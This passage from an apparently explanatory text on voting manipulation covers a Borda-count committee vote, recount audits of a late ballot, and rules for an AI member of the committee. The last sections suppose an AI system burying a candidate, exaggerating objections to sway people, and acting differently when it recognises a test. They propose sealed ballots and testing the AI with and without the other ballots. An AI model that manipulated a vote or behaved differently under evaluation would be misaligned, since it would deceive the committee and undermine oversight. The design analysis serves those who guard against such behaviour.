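Adding chance can also elect an option that most people dislike. If one of Borda's 21 ballots were drawn at random and its first choice elected, A would win 38 per cent of the time, although 13 electors put A last. The group also needs a draw that nobody can predict or influence. Hartman and colleagues note that governments sometimes use randomisation to encourage honest tax reports, but think people are very unlikely to accept it in high-stakes votes.

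### Recounting without the late report

A group can check afterwards how much the last ballot mattered instead of trying to prevent manipulation. An auditor counts the votes without that ballot, then with each possible ballot in its place. In the hiring committee's vote, B wins without the fifth ballot, and the submitted ballot, A>C>D>B, is one of only two that elect A outright.

The audit establishes that the fifth member had the power to choose between A and B and used it to elect A. It can't establish that the member lied, because someone who sincerely ranked the applicants A>C>D>B would have submitted the same ballot. Repeating the audit for every member makes this clear. Ties go to the alphabetically first option:

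| Member | Submitted ballot | Winner without it | Possible winners if the member changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B>A>C>D | A | A, B, C |
| 2 | B>A>D>C | A | A, B, C |
| 3 | B>C>D>A | A | A |
| 4 | A>C>D>B | B | A, B |
| 5 | A>C>D>B | B | A, B |

The audit gives identical results for the fourth and fifth members, so if the fourth was sincere, it doesn't distinguish an honest member from a dishonest one. It also doesn't single out the late ballot, since four of the five members could each have changed the winner with the other ballots fixed.

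An organiser who discarded influential late ballots would deprive honest late voters of their vote when it mattered. A second vote between A and B would be fairer, and nobody could gain by lying in it. B would win by three votes to two. But members who expected a second vote could lie in the first to influence which two applicants reached it.

The audit requires the organiser to keep a record of who submitted which ballot, so the ballots are not secret. Recounting a committee's votes takes little work. With more options, an auditor can use the test from an earlier section instead of trying every ranking. For a reward model, each recount could require retraining the model.

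### Rules for AI inputs

Suppose the fifth member of the committee is an AI system. The organiser can require its ballot before it sees any of the others, and keep that ballot sealed until the other four members have voted. The system then can't tailor a lie to the actual totals, and the other members can't adjust their votes to its ballot. It may still predict their preferences from emails or past decisions, so the organiser also has to restrict what else it can read. The drawback is that the system can't learn from the other members' ballots. A colleague's low ranking of B, for example, might reflect a problem with B's references that the system missed.

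An organiser can also test a model in a way that is hard to do with people, by having it rank the applicants several times with the other ballots in its prompt and several times without them. If it usually puts B second without the ballots and last with them, that is evidence of burying that a recount can't provide. It isn't proof, because the ballots may have given the model an honest reason to think less of B. A model that recognises the test could also behave differently during it.

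Publishing the AI system's report separately makes its influence visible. The organiser would announce that the four human members chose B by 9 points to 7, and that the system ranked A first. Burying B would then not change the totals, though the system could still exaggerate its objections to B to persuade people. The group also needs a rule for what happens when the two results differ. If the chair decides after seeing both, the chair becomes the last participant to choose. If the group instead asks the system to choose between the humans' top two options, the system has no reason to lie about which it prefers, but it gets the deciding vote whenever the results differ.

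A system with no vote cannot cast a false ballot. However, the committee loses whatever the system's judgement would have added, and ties are more likely with four voters than with five. The system can still influence the result if it summarises the applications, drafts the shortlist or advises members before they vote. Limiting that influence means giving up some of the help the committee wanted from an AI system.
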